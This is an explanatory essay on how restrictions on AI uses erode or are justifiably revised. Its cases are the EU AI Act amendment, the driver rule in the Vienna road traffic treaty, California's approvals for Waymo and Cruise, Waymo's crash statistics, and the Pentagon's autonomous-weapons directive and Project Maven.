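# How off-limits uses of AI become routine

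## What is an off-limits use of AI, and when has it eroded?

In 2018 Google promised in its AI principles not to design or deploy AI for weapons. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified projects for "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

An off-limits use of AI is one that a restriction rules out, either entirely or until someone meets stated conditions. A restriction is a declared limit of any form. Governments, companies and professions have restricted AI in driving, weapons targeting, lending, medicine and policing, and many of the restricted uses are now ordinary. Some of these restrictions eroded, meaning they went away while the concern behind them remained. Others rested on doubt about whether a system worked, and lifting them once it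 did was sensible.

Such limits are often called "red lines" in public debate. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, separates limits on what people may do with AI from limits on what an AI system may do on its own, such as copying itself. A state can punish a person after they misuse a tool, but a limit on a system's own conduct may have to be built into its design. Most restrictions old enough to have a history cover what people do with AI.

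### Who can change a restriction, and at what cost

Restrictions come in four kinds: laws, approval gates, voluntary commitments and professional norms. They differ mainly in who has the power to loosen them.

A law binds everyone it covers, and changing it normally takes a legislature. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on AI so far, took more than three years to go from its first draft in April 2021 to signature, according to Smuha (2025) in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed changes to the Act in November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the steps that followed: a position from the European Parliament on 26 March 2026, a provisional deal with the Council of the EU (the member states' governments) on 7 May, a vote in Parliament on 16 June and adoption by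 the Council on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, after about eight months of public steps. It loosened the Act by giving companies more time to meet some duties, but it also added prohibitions, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

An approval gate, usually licensing or certification, allows a use only after a named authority has reviewed it. The World Economic Forum group suggests that certifiers might ask for a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given purpose in a given setting. Whoever runs the gate can allow more uses without changing the rule, by approving more applications or asking for less evidence. This takes much less effort than passing a new law, though the decision can usually be traced to a named person.

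A voluntary commitment is a restriction that an organisation sets for itself and can withdraw without anyone's consent. When Google made its weapons promise, it also announced, on the same page, a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". An organisation that withdraws a commitment risks opposition from staff and customers and damage to its reputation. More than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive against the classified work, and Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that a director had left over the contracts, but neither protest had the power to stop Google.

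A professional norm is a practice that members of an occupation expect of one another, such as the expectation that a doctor assesses a patient before prescribing. It changes gradually, without a formal repeal, as enough practitioners start to behave differently, and the first to do so risk a complaint or a lawsuit. Norms can also affect what is legal. The legal scholar Russell Korobkin explains in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) that when a law requires only what is commercially reasonable, legality depends on what others in the same business do. A change in common practice then changes what the law permits without a vote by legislators.

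### Prohibited uses and high-risk uses

The AI Act distinguishes between AI uses that it prohibits and those that it permits under conditions. People often say that a law "bans" a use when it only sets conditions on it. Article 5 of the Act prohibits nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The newest prohibition, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, has applied only since 2 December 2026.

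High-risk uses, such as software that scores loan applicants or sorts job applications, are lawful, but the Act requires their suppliers to manage risks, keep logs, arrange for human oversight and register the system in an EU database, among other duties. The same technology can be forbidden for some uses and high-risk for others. The Act forbids emotion recognition at work and in schools, and lists other uses of it as high-risk.

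The two lists also change by different routes, according to the European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Only new legislation can alter the prohibitions, but the Commission can amend the main list of high-risk uses by "delegated act", a measure it adopts itself under powers the Act gives it. To add a use, it must find a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk of harm and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. Although prohibitions are harder to change, the Act does not require legislators to show any of this before deleting one.

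### Bright lines and standards

A bright-line rule forbids a defined act outright, whereas a standard requires judgment in each case. In Korobkin's traffic example, a speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, so a driver going 66 has broken the law whatever the weather. An instruction to drive carefully is a standard, because somebody has to consider the rain, the traffic and the road to decide whether the driver obeyed it. According to Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards.

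A bright line is hard to write, since lawmakers must think through many situations in advance, but easy to apply. A standard is easier to write and harder to apply. Korobkin concludes that rules suit situations that recur often in the same form, and that standards work better where the facts vary widely or the right answer changes over time. He gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to require one year and cheap enough to require the next. A rule fixed in the first year would be wrong in the second, while a standard requiring whatever precautions are worth their cost would be right in both.

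That is a serious argument for standards in AI, where the technology changes quickly. But the same flexibility is a drawback for anyone who wants a fixed limit, because a standard can come to allow more without any change in its wording. Google's current position is that AI should not serve autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". This is a standard, because someone has to decide what counts as appropriate.

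A prohibition is not always a bright line. Many of the AI Act's prohibitions, as Smuha observes, come with detailed qualifications and exceptions. Korobkin treats rules and standards as the two ends of a spectrum, and legal limits move along it in both directions. For example, if one court holds that a flat without heating is not "habitable", and later courts simply follow that ruling, the habitability standard has produced a rule about heating. Movement from rule to standard matters more for off-limits uses of AI, and it happens in several ways.

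### Five ways a restriction loosens

The plainest form of erosion is repeal, as when a legislature deletes an article from a law or a company takes a sentence off its website. Postponement has the same effect until a set date. The AI Act's duties on the main list of high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* shows that the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027.

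Adding exceptions to a restriction narrows it without removing it. The effect depends on whether people can know the exceptions in advance. If a speed limit has a written exception for ambulances, every driver can still tell what it requires. If judges occasionally excuse a driver who sped to avoid a collision or to get a sick friend to hospital, Korobkin would still call the limit a rule, though an impure one. Once judges excuse speeding often and for reasons nobody could have predicted, the limit becomes a suggestion to drive sensibly.

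A restriction can also loosen through redefinition, when its wording stays the same but is read more narrowly. Google's 2018 promise covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. On a narrow reading, a general-purpose model has no such purpose, even if a customer uses it to help choose targets. Words such as "driver", "autonomous" and "decision" can be reinterpreted in similar ways.

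Non-enforcement changes neither a rule's wording nor its meaning. Korobkin argues that, at the extreme, a rule that officials enforce rarely or at random has become a standard, because nobody can predict from its text what will happen to those who break it. New laws can start out in a similar position. The AI Act's first prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them were due only on 2 August 2026, and in May 2026 the European Commission reported that member states were still designating the authorities that would enforce them. For eighteen months the bans were legally binding, but there was hardly any public means of enforcing them. Enforcing a ban late is different from loosening it, but companies experience a ban without consequences in both cases.

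Finally, human approval can become nominal. Many restrictions let an AI system recommend actions only if a person approves each one before it takes effect (a "human in the loop"). A reviewer with hundreds of recommendations to clear, a few seconds for each and no independent information can do little more than click "approve". Comparing how often the system errs with how often the reviewer catches the error helps show whether this has happened. A low rejection rate alone does not prove it, because the system may be right most of the time.

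Repeal and written exceptions make dated changes to a rule's text, which journalists, courts and opponents can find. Redefinition, non-enforcement and nominal approval may leave the text unchanged, so anyone who tracks restrictions only by reading the current rules will miss much of the loosening.

### Telling erosion from justified revision

A restriction that loosens has not necessarily eroded. The loosening is a justified revision if evidence had answered the reason for the restriction by the time it loosened. Three questions separate the two:

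1. What reason did the people who set the restriction give for it?
2. What would have answered that reason?
3. Had that happened when the restriction loosened?

In a hypothetical case, a county uses software to rank emergency calls but bars it from sending or withholding an ambulance unless a dispatcher agrees. The county's stated reason is that, in a trial, the software missed one in twenty cardiac arrests when the caller spoke little English, while dispatchers missed one in fifty. A new trial on the same kind of call would fairly clearly answer this concern if the software missed no more arrests than the dispatchers did.

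Suppose that three years later a university hospital runs that trial and finds that the software now misses one arrest in sixty, while the dispatchers do no better than before. The county then drops the requirement, which is a justified revision.

Now suppose no such trial takes place. The county is short of dispatchers, callers are waiting, and the software's vendor reports that accuracy across all calls has risen from 94 to 97 per cent. The county drops the requirement. This is erosion, because although the shortage is real and the vendor's figure may well be correct, neither shows how the software handles callers who speak little English. If a study a year later shows that the software does well with those callers, the county was lucky, because it did not know that when it dropped the requirement.

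The limit could also erode without the county changing the rule, if dispatchers' approval becomes nominal. Suppose the county gives them five seconds per call, and out of a thousand calls, the software ranks fifty wrongly and dispatchers correct two. The requirement is still in the rulebook, and the original worry is as valid as before.

In real cases, an authority may give several reasons, each of which needs its own answer, or it may give none. Google's 2018 page listed weapons among the applications the company would not pursue but gave no separate reason for that item, so a later reader has to reconstruct the reason from what the company and its staff said at the time. Stated reasons can also hide other ones, but the test uses the stated reason because outsiders can check it.

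Some restrictions also rest on reasons that no measurement could answer. The European Commission describes the practices in Article 5 as violating fundamental rights and EU values "by their inherent nature", and a more accurate social-scoring system would not meet that objection. Legislators might one day lift the ban because they no longer share the objection or think another need outweighs it. By the test that would be erosion, because the objection would remain unanswered, but it would not necessarily be wrong. Some restrictions are mistakes from the start, and a society may be better off without them even if nobody ever produced the evidence originally asked for.

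### Uses that nobody banned

The test applies only if there was a restriction, and people often misremember whether there was one. Google never promised to avoid all military work. It ruled out weapons but said on the same page that it would continue working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The AI Act does not ban automated credit scoring or all police facial recognition. It bans police from using facial recognition to identify people in real time in publicly accessible places, with exceptions, and treats other remote biometric identification as high-risk.

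Anyone who assumes a ban that never existed will mistake the spread of a permitted use for the collapse of that ban. Each case therefore has to begin with the original text, including its exact wording, who issued it, whom it bound and what exceptions it originally contained.

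## How did cars without a human driver become legal?

The original text for driverless cars is the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a treaty signed in Vienna. Article 8 requires that "every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver" and that the driver "shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". Article 13 adds that drivers must keep their vehicle under control in all circumstances, so that they can take proper care and carry out any manoeuvre the situation demands. The treaty defines a driver as "any person who drives", which also covers people guiding cattle along a road. Its stated aims are to ease international traffic and to make roads safer through uniform rules. It gives no separate reason for requiring a driver, and in 1968 there was no alternative to one.

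The treaty has 91 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* record, and each has to keep its traffic law in line with the treaty. The United States is not a party, but it belongs to an earlier treaty, signed in Geneva in 1949, which has almost the same wording about drivers.

### Two amendments to the treaty

Governments disagreed about whether those words ruled out driverless cars. In *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2020) sets out three readings. On the strictest reading, only a person who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver, so some driverless cars would break the treaty. On a looser reading, a person who sets the destination or can order the car to stop is also a driver. On the third reading, the treaties were written without automation in mind, so the driver rule does not apply to it.

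Countries that had copied the Vienna rule into their own traffic codes tended towards the strict reading and wanted an amendment. Germany, Italy, France, Belgium and Austria proposed the first one in 2014. According to a Reuters report carried by IOL, their motive was commercial, because their luxury carmakers believed they were ready to overtake Google and did not want the law to hold them back. The amendment came into force on 23 March 2016. According to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*, it allowed systems that take over driving tasks if they met UN vehicle regulations or if the driver could override them or switch them off. A person still had to be in the car and able to take the wheel.

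The second amendment, Article 34 bis, removed that need. Eight countries, including France, Sweden and Russia, proposed it in the *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (UNECE, 2020). UNECE is the UN commission that looks after the treaty. The requirement for a driver is now "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the technical rules and traffic law of the country it is in. This applies only within that country, so no party to the treaty has to accept driverless cars because its neighbour does.

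This openly redefines the driver rule, which is still in the treaty but can now be satisfied by a car with nobody in it. Smith explains that the drafters left the wording ambiguous on purpose. Countries that thought driverless cars were illegal could treat the wording as a change, and countries that thought they were legal could treat it as confirmation. The second group included countries bound by the 1949 treaty, which is practically impossible to amend.

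Amending the treaty was also easier than it sounds, because parties that don't object count as consenting. The UN circulated Article 34 bis in January 2021, too few parties objected within a year to block it, and it came into force in July 2022.

In their memorandum, the sponsors mentioned the "potential" of automated driving to make roads safer but cited no crash data. In effect, the amendment left the safety question to national regulators, some of whom had already taken it up. Smith noted in 2020 that many parties to the treaty were changing their own laws before the treaty changed, and that once automated driving became common, people could use that fact to argue it was lawful.

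Germany was one of them. Its 2017 law let drivers take their attention off the road while an approved system drove, provided they stayed ready to take over. A second law in 2021, a year before Article 34 bis took effect, let vehicles run in approved areas with no driver aboard, as long as a remote human supervisor could shut them down. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a standard rather than a bright line, but it is fairly demanding because average human driving includes drunk and distracted driving. The Act also moves responsibility for how the car drives from the person inside it to the company behind the system.

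### California's approval gate

The United States never had a national ban on driverless cars. Smith had earlier examined the 1949 treaty, federal vehicle rules and the traffic codes of all fifty states, on the principle that whatever the law does not prohibit is permitted. He concluded that automated driving was "probably legal", according to a summary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre.

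The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012), the state's first law on autonomous vehicles, states that California "presently does not prohibit or specifically regulate" them. The law therefore added a restriction, though its stated aim was to encourage these vehicles while making sure that companies test and operate them safely. Automotive Fleet (2012) reported that the governor signed the law at Google's headquarters. Companies could test only with a licensed person in the driver's seat, watching the road and able to take over at once, and with $5 million of insurance. For anything beyond testing, they needed approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had to grant it once satisfied that the vehicles were safe. The legislature planned for driverless operation from the start, letting the DMV approve cars with an empty driver's seat and add conditions if it saw fit.

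The legislature intended the DMV's rules to be ready by the start of 2015. According to the California DMV history, the department didn't produce a first draft until December of that year, then revised it several times, and the rules received final approval in February 2018. From 2 April 2018 the department could approve tests with nobody at the wheel.

Companies needed a second permit, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to carry passengers for money. The commission first allowed only free rides, then created a permit for paid ones in 2020. On 10 August 2023 it let Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* gave the same permission to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise already had a permit for paid driverless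 rides at night in parts of the city.

For *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), the California Public Utilities Commission checked that Waymo had a DMV permit, had operated a representative vehicle on California roads for thirty days, and had a plan for keeping passengers safe. The commission judged whether the application was complete and the plan reasonable, but set no maximum crash rate. San Francisco's transport agencies objected that driverless cars had blocked traffic, and asked for expansion in steps, with public data at each step. Most of the incidents they had recorded did not involve Waymo, but they could not tell whether this was because Waymo drove better or because it drove less. Commission staff ruled that these were policy objections or attempts to reopen earlier decisions, neither of which was valid grounds for a protest.

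The commission voted 3–1 in favour. Mission Local (2023) reported that one of the three in favour had been Cruise's lawyer from 2019 to 2021 and did not recuse himself. The dissenter wanted to wait until 1 November so that both companies could explain how they would keep their cars out of the way at emergency scenes. Police and fire chiefs had told the commission that week the cars were not ready.

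### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that the Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her more than 20 feet. Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, left out the dragging. The company later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

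The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main grounds: the vehicles were not safe for public operation, and the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV's order, Cruise had not disclosed the pullover manoeuvre at a meeting the day after the crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

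The delay sought by the dissenting commissioner would still have been in effect on the date of the crash, but it might not have prevented the crash because Cruise already had its night-time permit. The episode shows a general weakness of approval requirements, which is that the regulator relies on the applicant for much of its evidence. But the DMV could suspend its approval in three weeks without asking the legislature.

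### Heavier vehicles and fewer controls

California has since loosened and tightened its rules at the same time. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced on 28 April that companies could apply to test and operate driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, which the state had previously prohibited. In 2023, the governor had vetoed a bill to keep heavy trucks from running driverless, according to New India Abroad.

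The new rules require companies to test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying for commercial use. Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the company must submit a safety case. Police can now issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. San Francisco's agencies and the dissenting commissioner had raised similar concerns about emergencies in 2023.

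The test mileage requirement is modest. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts US drivers at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, an ordinary driver would average about one crash in 500,000 miles and 0.1 in 50,000. Testing over these distances can reveal a very bad system, but a clean record can't distinguish a good system from an average one, so the judgment of safety depends mostly on the safety case.

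The federal obstacle was vehicle design, because US safety standards were written for cars with a human at the controls. NHTSA can exempt vehicles, and in July 2026 it gave the robotaxi company Zoox the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). The agency is also changing the standards. In June it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. In July its head said it would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026).

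Regulators required brake pedals to let a driver brake, so dropping the pedal from a car with no driver is not in itself erosion. Safety now depends on whether the software brakes well enough, and the United States has granted exemptions before creating a national test for that. The rulemaking agenda published by the White House budget office (OMB) lists a plan to ask the public how to assess driving performance, with repeatable tests to follow. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was working on requirements for how driverless cars behave.

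### The other route: driver assistance

Tesla's system reached the public without going through California's approval process for autonomous cars. The 2012 law does not count a car as autonomous if its systems cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". The legislature meant to exclude features such as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. But the definition depends on whether a person has to watch, so a system can do nearly all of the driving and still count as driver assistance as long as its maker requires supervision.

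Tesla released its Autopilot software to customers in 2015 and began letting selected owners try "Full Self-Driving" on city streets in 2020. It improved both through software updates to cars people already owned. Waymo had to show regulators each new stage, whereas Tesla's customers supervised the software themselves, and the law treated them as the drivers throughout.

Supervision is the weak point, because a person who watches a system drive well for hundreds of hours has less and less reason to pay attention and can end up supervising in name only. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update that added more warnings. In June 2025 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat instead of behind the wheel.

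Crash counts are a poor measure of how safe this route has been. Tesla accounts for most of the driver-assistance crashes that companies report to the federal government, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this mainly to the size of Tesla's fleet. A fair comparison would use crashes per mile, with the system on and for human driving on the same kinds of road.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

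Waymo's figures come closer to that. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver by December 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026, according to company figures cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Three studies compare parts of that record with human driving:

| Miles | Human comparison group | Result for Waymo |
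|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for vehicle type, road type and underreporting | 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury; 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims of drivers in the same postal areas | 88% fewer property-damage claims; 92% fewer injury claims |
| 56.7 million | Human crash rates for eleven types of crash | Largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections |

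The insurance study also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance features. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims, so having newer cars does not explain the gap.

Waymo employees worked on all three studies, which is a reason for caution, though the police reports and insurance claims come from outside the company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides a partial check. It uses the crash reports that every driverless operator must file with the federal government to compare only the mix of crash types. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, which fits the Waymo results. The method cannot show how often crashes happen because it does not use mileage.

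These effects are large and have held up as the mileage grew, but they apply only to Waymo in the cities where it operates. Cruise had a permit from the same regulators, and its cars failed in a way that nobody could have predicted from Waymo's average record.

### How many miles would prove that fewer people die?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they need far more driving to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND worked out how much. The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet were exactly that dangerous. If λ is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn). To be 95 per cent confident that the fleet is safer than that, its clean record must be one that an equally dangerous fleet would achieve at most 5 per cent of the time:

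e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn ≈ 3.0

n ≈ 3.0 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. If the benchmark is the higher 2022 rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance falls to about 224 million miles.

Waymo took at most two months to drive the last 29 million miles before it reached 200 million. At that pace it would have passed 275 million in the summer of 2026. But the 275-million-mile requirement assumes no deaths. The same method requires about 435 million miles after one death and about 578 million after two. Researchers also have to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

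Passing the 275-million-mile mark would show that the fleet is probably safer than average, but not by how much. Estimating a death rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant, while Waymo keeps changing its software and adding cities. And the national death rate includes fast rural roads, where Waymo has driven little. Current mileage is therefore strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths, although it would be surprising if a system that avoids nine in ten injury claims killed more people.

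### Does waiting cost lives?

If proving that driverless cars are safe takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving, regulators cannot have that proof before they allow the cars on the road. Supporters of early approval add that people also die while regulators wait. Human drivers were involved in crashes that killed 36,560 people in the United States in 2018, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* finds no improvement in the death rate since 2014. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves modelled the effects of allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, compared with waiting until they were nearly perfect. In many of their scenarios, early approval saved hundreds of thousands of lives over thirty years.

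One objection is that the model assumes the cars are already safer, which a regulator cannot yet know. If a company is wrong or lies about how safe its cars are, deploying them adds deaths. A bad crash can also set the technology back, as one did at Cruise.

Human drivers would have been expected to cause about two deaths over Waymo's first 200 million miles, so even a perfect record would have saved only about two lives directly. A three-month pause in one city in 2023 would have led to almost no additional deaths, unless it also delayed the day when driverless cars replace a large share of human driving, in which case the toll could have been large. Years of refusal may cause that kind of delay, but it is hard to believe that a short pause to get answers about fire engines would. The argument that delay leads to deaths is therefore a good reason not to demand perfection, but it is a weak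 objection to asking for data.

### Erosion or justified revision?

Article 34 bis loosened the treaty in 2022, before anyone had shown that driverless cars in general met the treaty's aim of safety. Taken alone, the article would count as erosion. But it lets a country keep its own ban or set its own conditions, so the judgment depends on what each country requires before it allows the cars.

In 2012, California's concern was that companies should operate these cars safely. The evidence on injuries now answers that concern for Waymo, but much of it came late. The 7.1-million-mile study appeared after the CPUC had voted, and the commission had not asked for a crash rate. Like the county in the ambulance example, California was partly lucky with Waymo, but it was not lucky with Cruise.

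The concern about emergency scenes was unresolved in 2023, but the service grew anyway. In July 2026 the federal transport department was still telling companies to fix the problem. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department's statement that a driverless car unable to deal safely with emergency crews "is a danger to the general public".

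## How did AI become part of choosing military targets?

US policy has never banned autonomous weapons or required a person to approve each shot. Many people believe otherwise, including some who have to follow the policy. In 2021 an Army colonel who worked on counter-drone weapons said the rules required "a human within the decision cycle" to authorise an attack, and a four-star general said much the same about lethal force against people. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, explains in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that no such requirement exists. In June 2026 a Pentagon official still said that under the policy a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

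The policy is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It binds only that department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't cover law enforcement or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can find and attack targets with no further action from an operator. The weapon still counts as autonomous if somebody is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile sent after a particular tank column is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone told to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous, because a model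 of tank does not count as a specific group.

Neither definition mentions AI. Allen's example of an autonomous weapon is the Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone that circles an area for up to nine hours and attacks any radar whose signal matches one in its onboard library.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is loose. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), "appropriate" is "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. A person can make this judgment before the attack by assessing the area and deciding to launch the weapon, which then operates autonomously, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained in a separate note.

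Autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review. Three top officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. They must verify that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets, that testing covers realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

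Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at equipment such as incoming missiles are also exempt, as are weapons that use only non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

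The directive's stated purpose is to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit. The 2023 edition adds that the aim is an acceptable level of risk, since the lowest possible level would mean never attacking anything.

### What the 2023 edition changed

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had the same core, but the details differ:

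| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Same |
| Aim of testing | To "ensure" that weapons work as expected | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on each attack | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Exempt supervised defences | Those at staffed bases and on crewed vehicles | Also remote defences linked by network, and weapons protecting uncrewed vehicles |
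| Waiver for urgent need | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception, though another clause still requires legal reviews |
| Systems outside the directive | Unarmed uncrewed vehicles, among others | Also any system that is not a weapon system |

Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the rewrite, called the changes relatively minor and said the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). The ten-year rule explains the timing, but it is not a safety reason for the wider exemptions. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, told the outlet that a robot carrying supplies through enemy territory could now be given an automatic cannon for self-defense without senior approval. It could also fire on a tank formation, because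 the exemption covers attacks on equipment, although tanks usually have people inside. Other experts told the outlet that the new edition's main effect was to make the review usable, with a flowchart and a working group to guide applicants.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the rewrite left the central phrase about human judgment as ambiguous as before.

### Has any weapon gone through the review?

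In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or officials had waived the review for any that did. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to go through the review, and he took this as proof of how demanding it was. The lack of attempts may also mean that the exemptions covered what the services wanted to build.

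Since then the department has stopped answering the question. In January 2023 it told campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) asked officials over several months whether they had approved any autonomous weapon, and they repeatedly declined to say. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming". However, until the end of 2029 the department must send Congress's defence committees a yearly report on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and a more recent law requires it to tell them about waivers. Some members of Congress may therefore know whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon, but the public doesn't.

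On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The order refers to removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, quoted that phrase in a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, and asked how the new version would prevent attacks on friendly forces, including those that follow a targeting recommendation from AI software. Horowitz, by then out of government, was less worried about the rewrite because he expected the military to want weapons that work reliably.

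The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, but a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would put the review into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also spell out part of what human judgment requires, such as a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected its targets. It would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy, and the office that would test the weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

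### Project Maven

The US military adopted software that helps people choose targets while officials debated weapons that choose targets on their own. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. At first the software labelled objects such as vehicles in drone video, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its staff protested.

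The project moved in steps from labelling vehicles to helping people choose which ones to destroy. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources on a digital map. Users can turn something the software has detected into a proposed target and send it to a unit that can strike it. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, said that Maven had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The same year Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that an Army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

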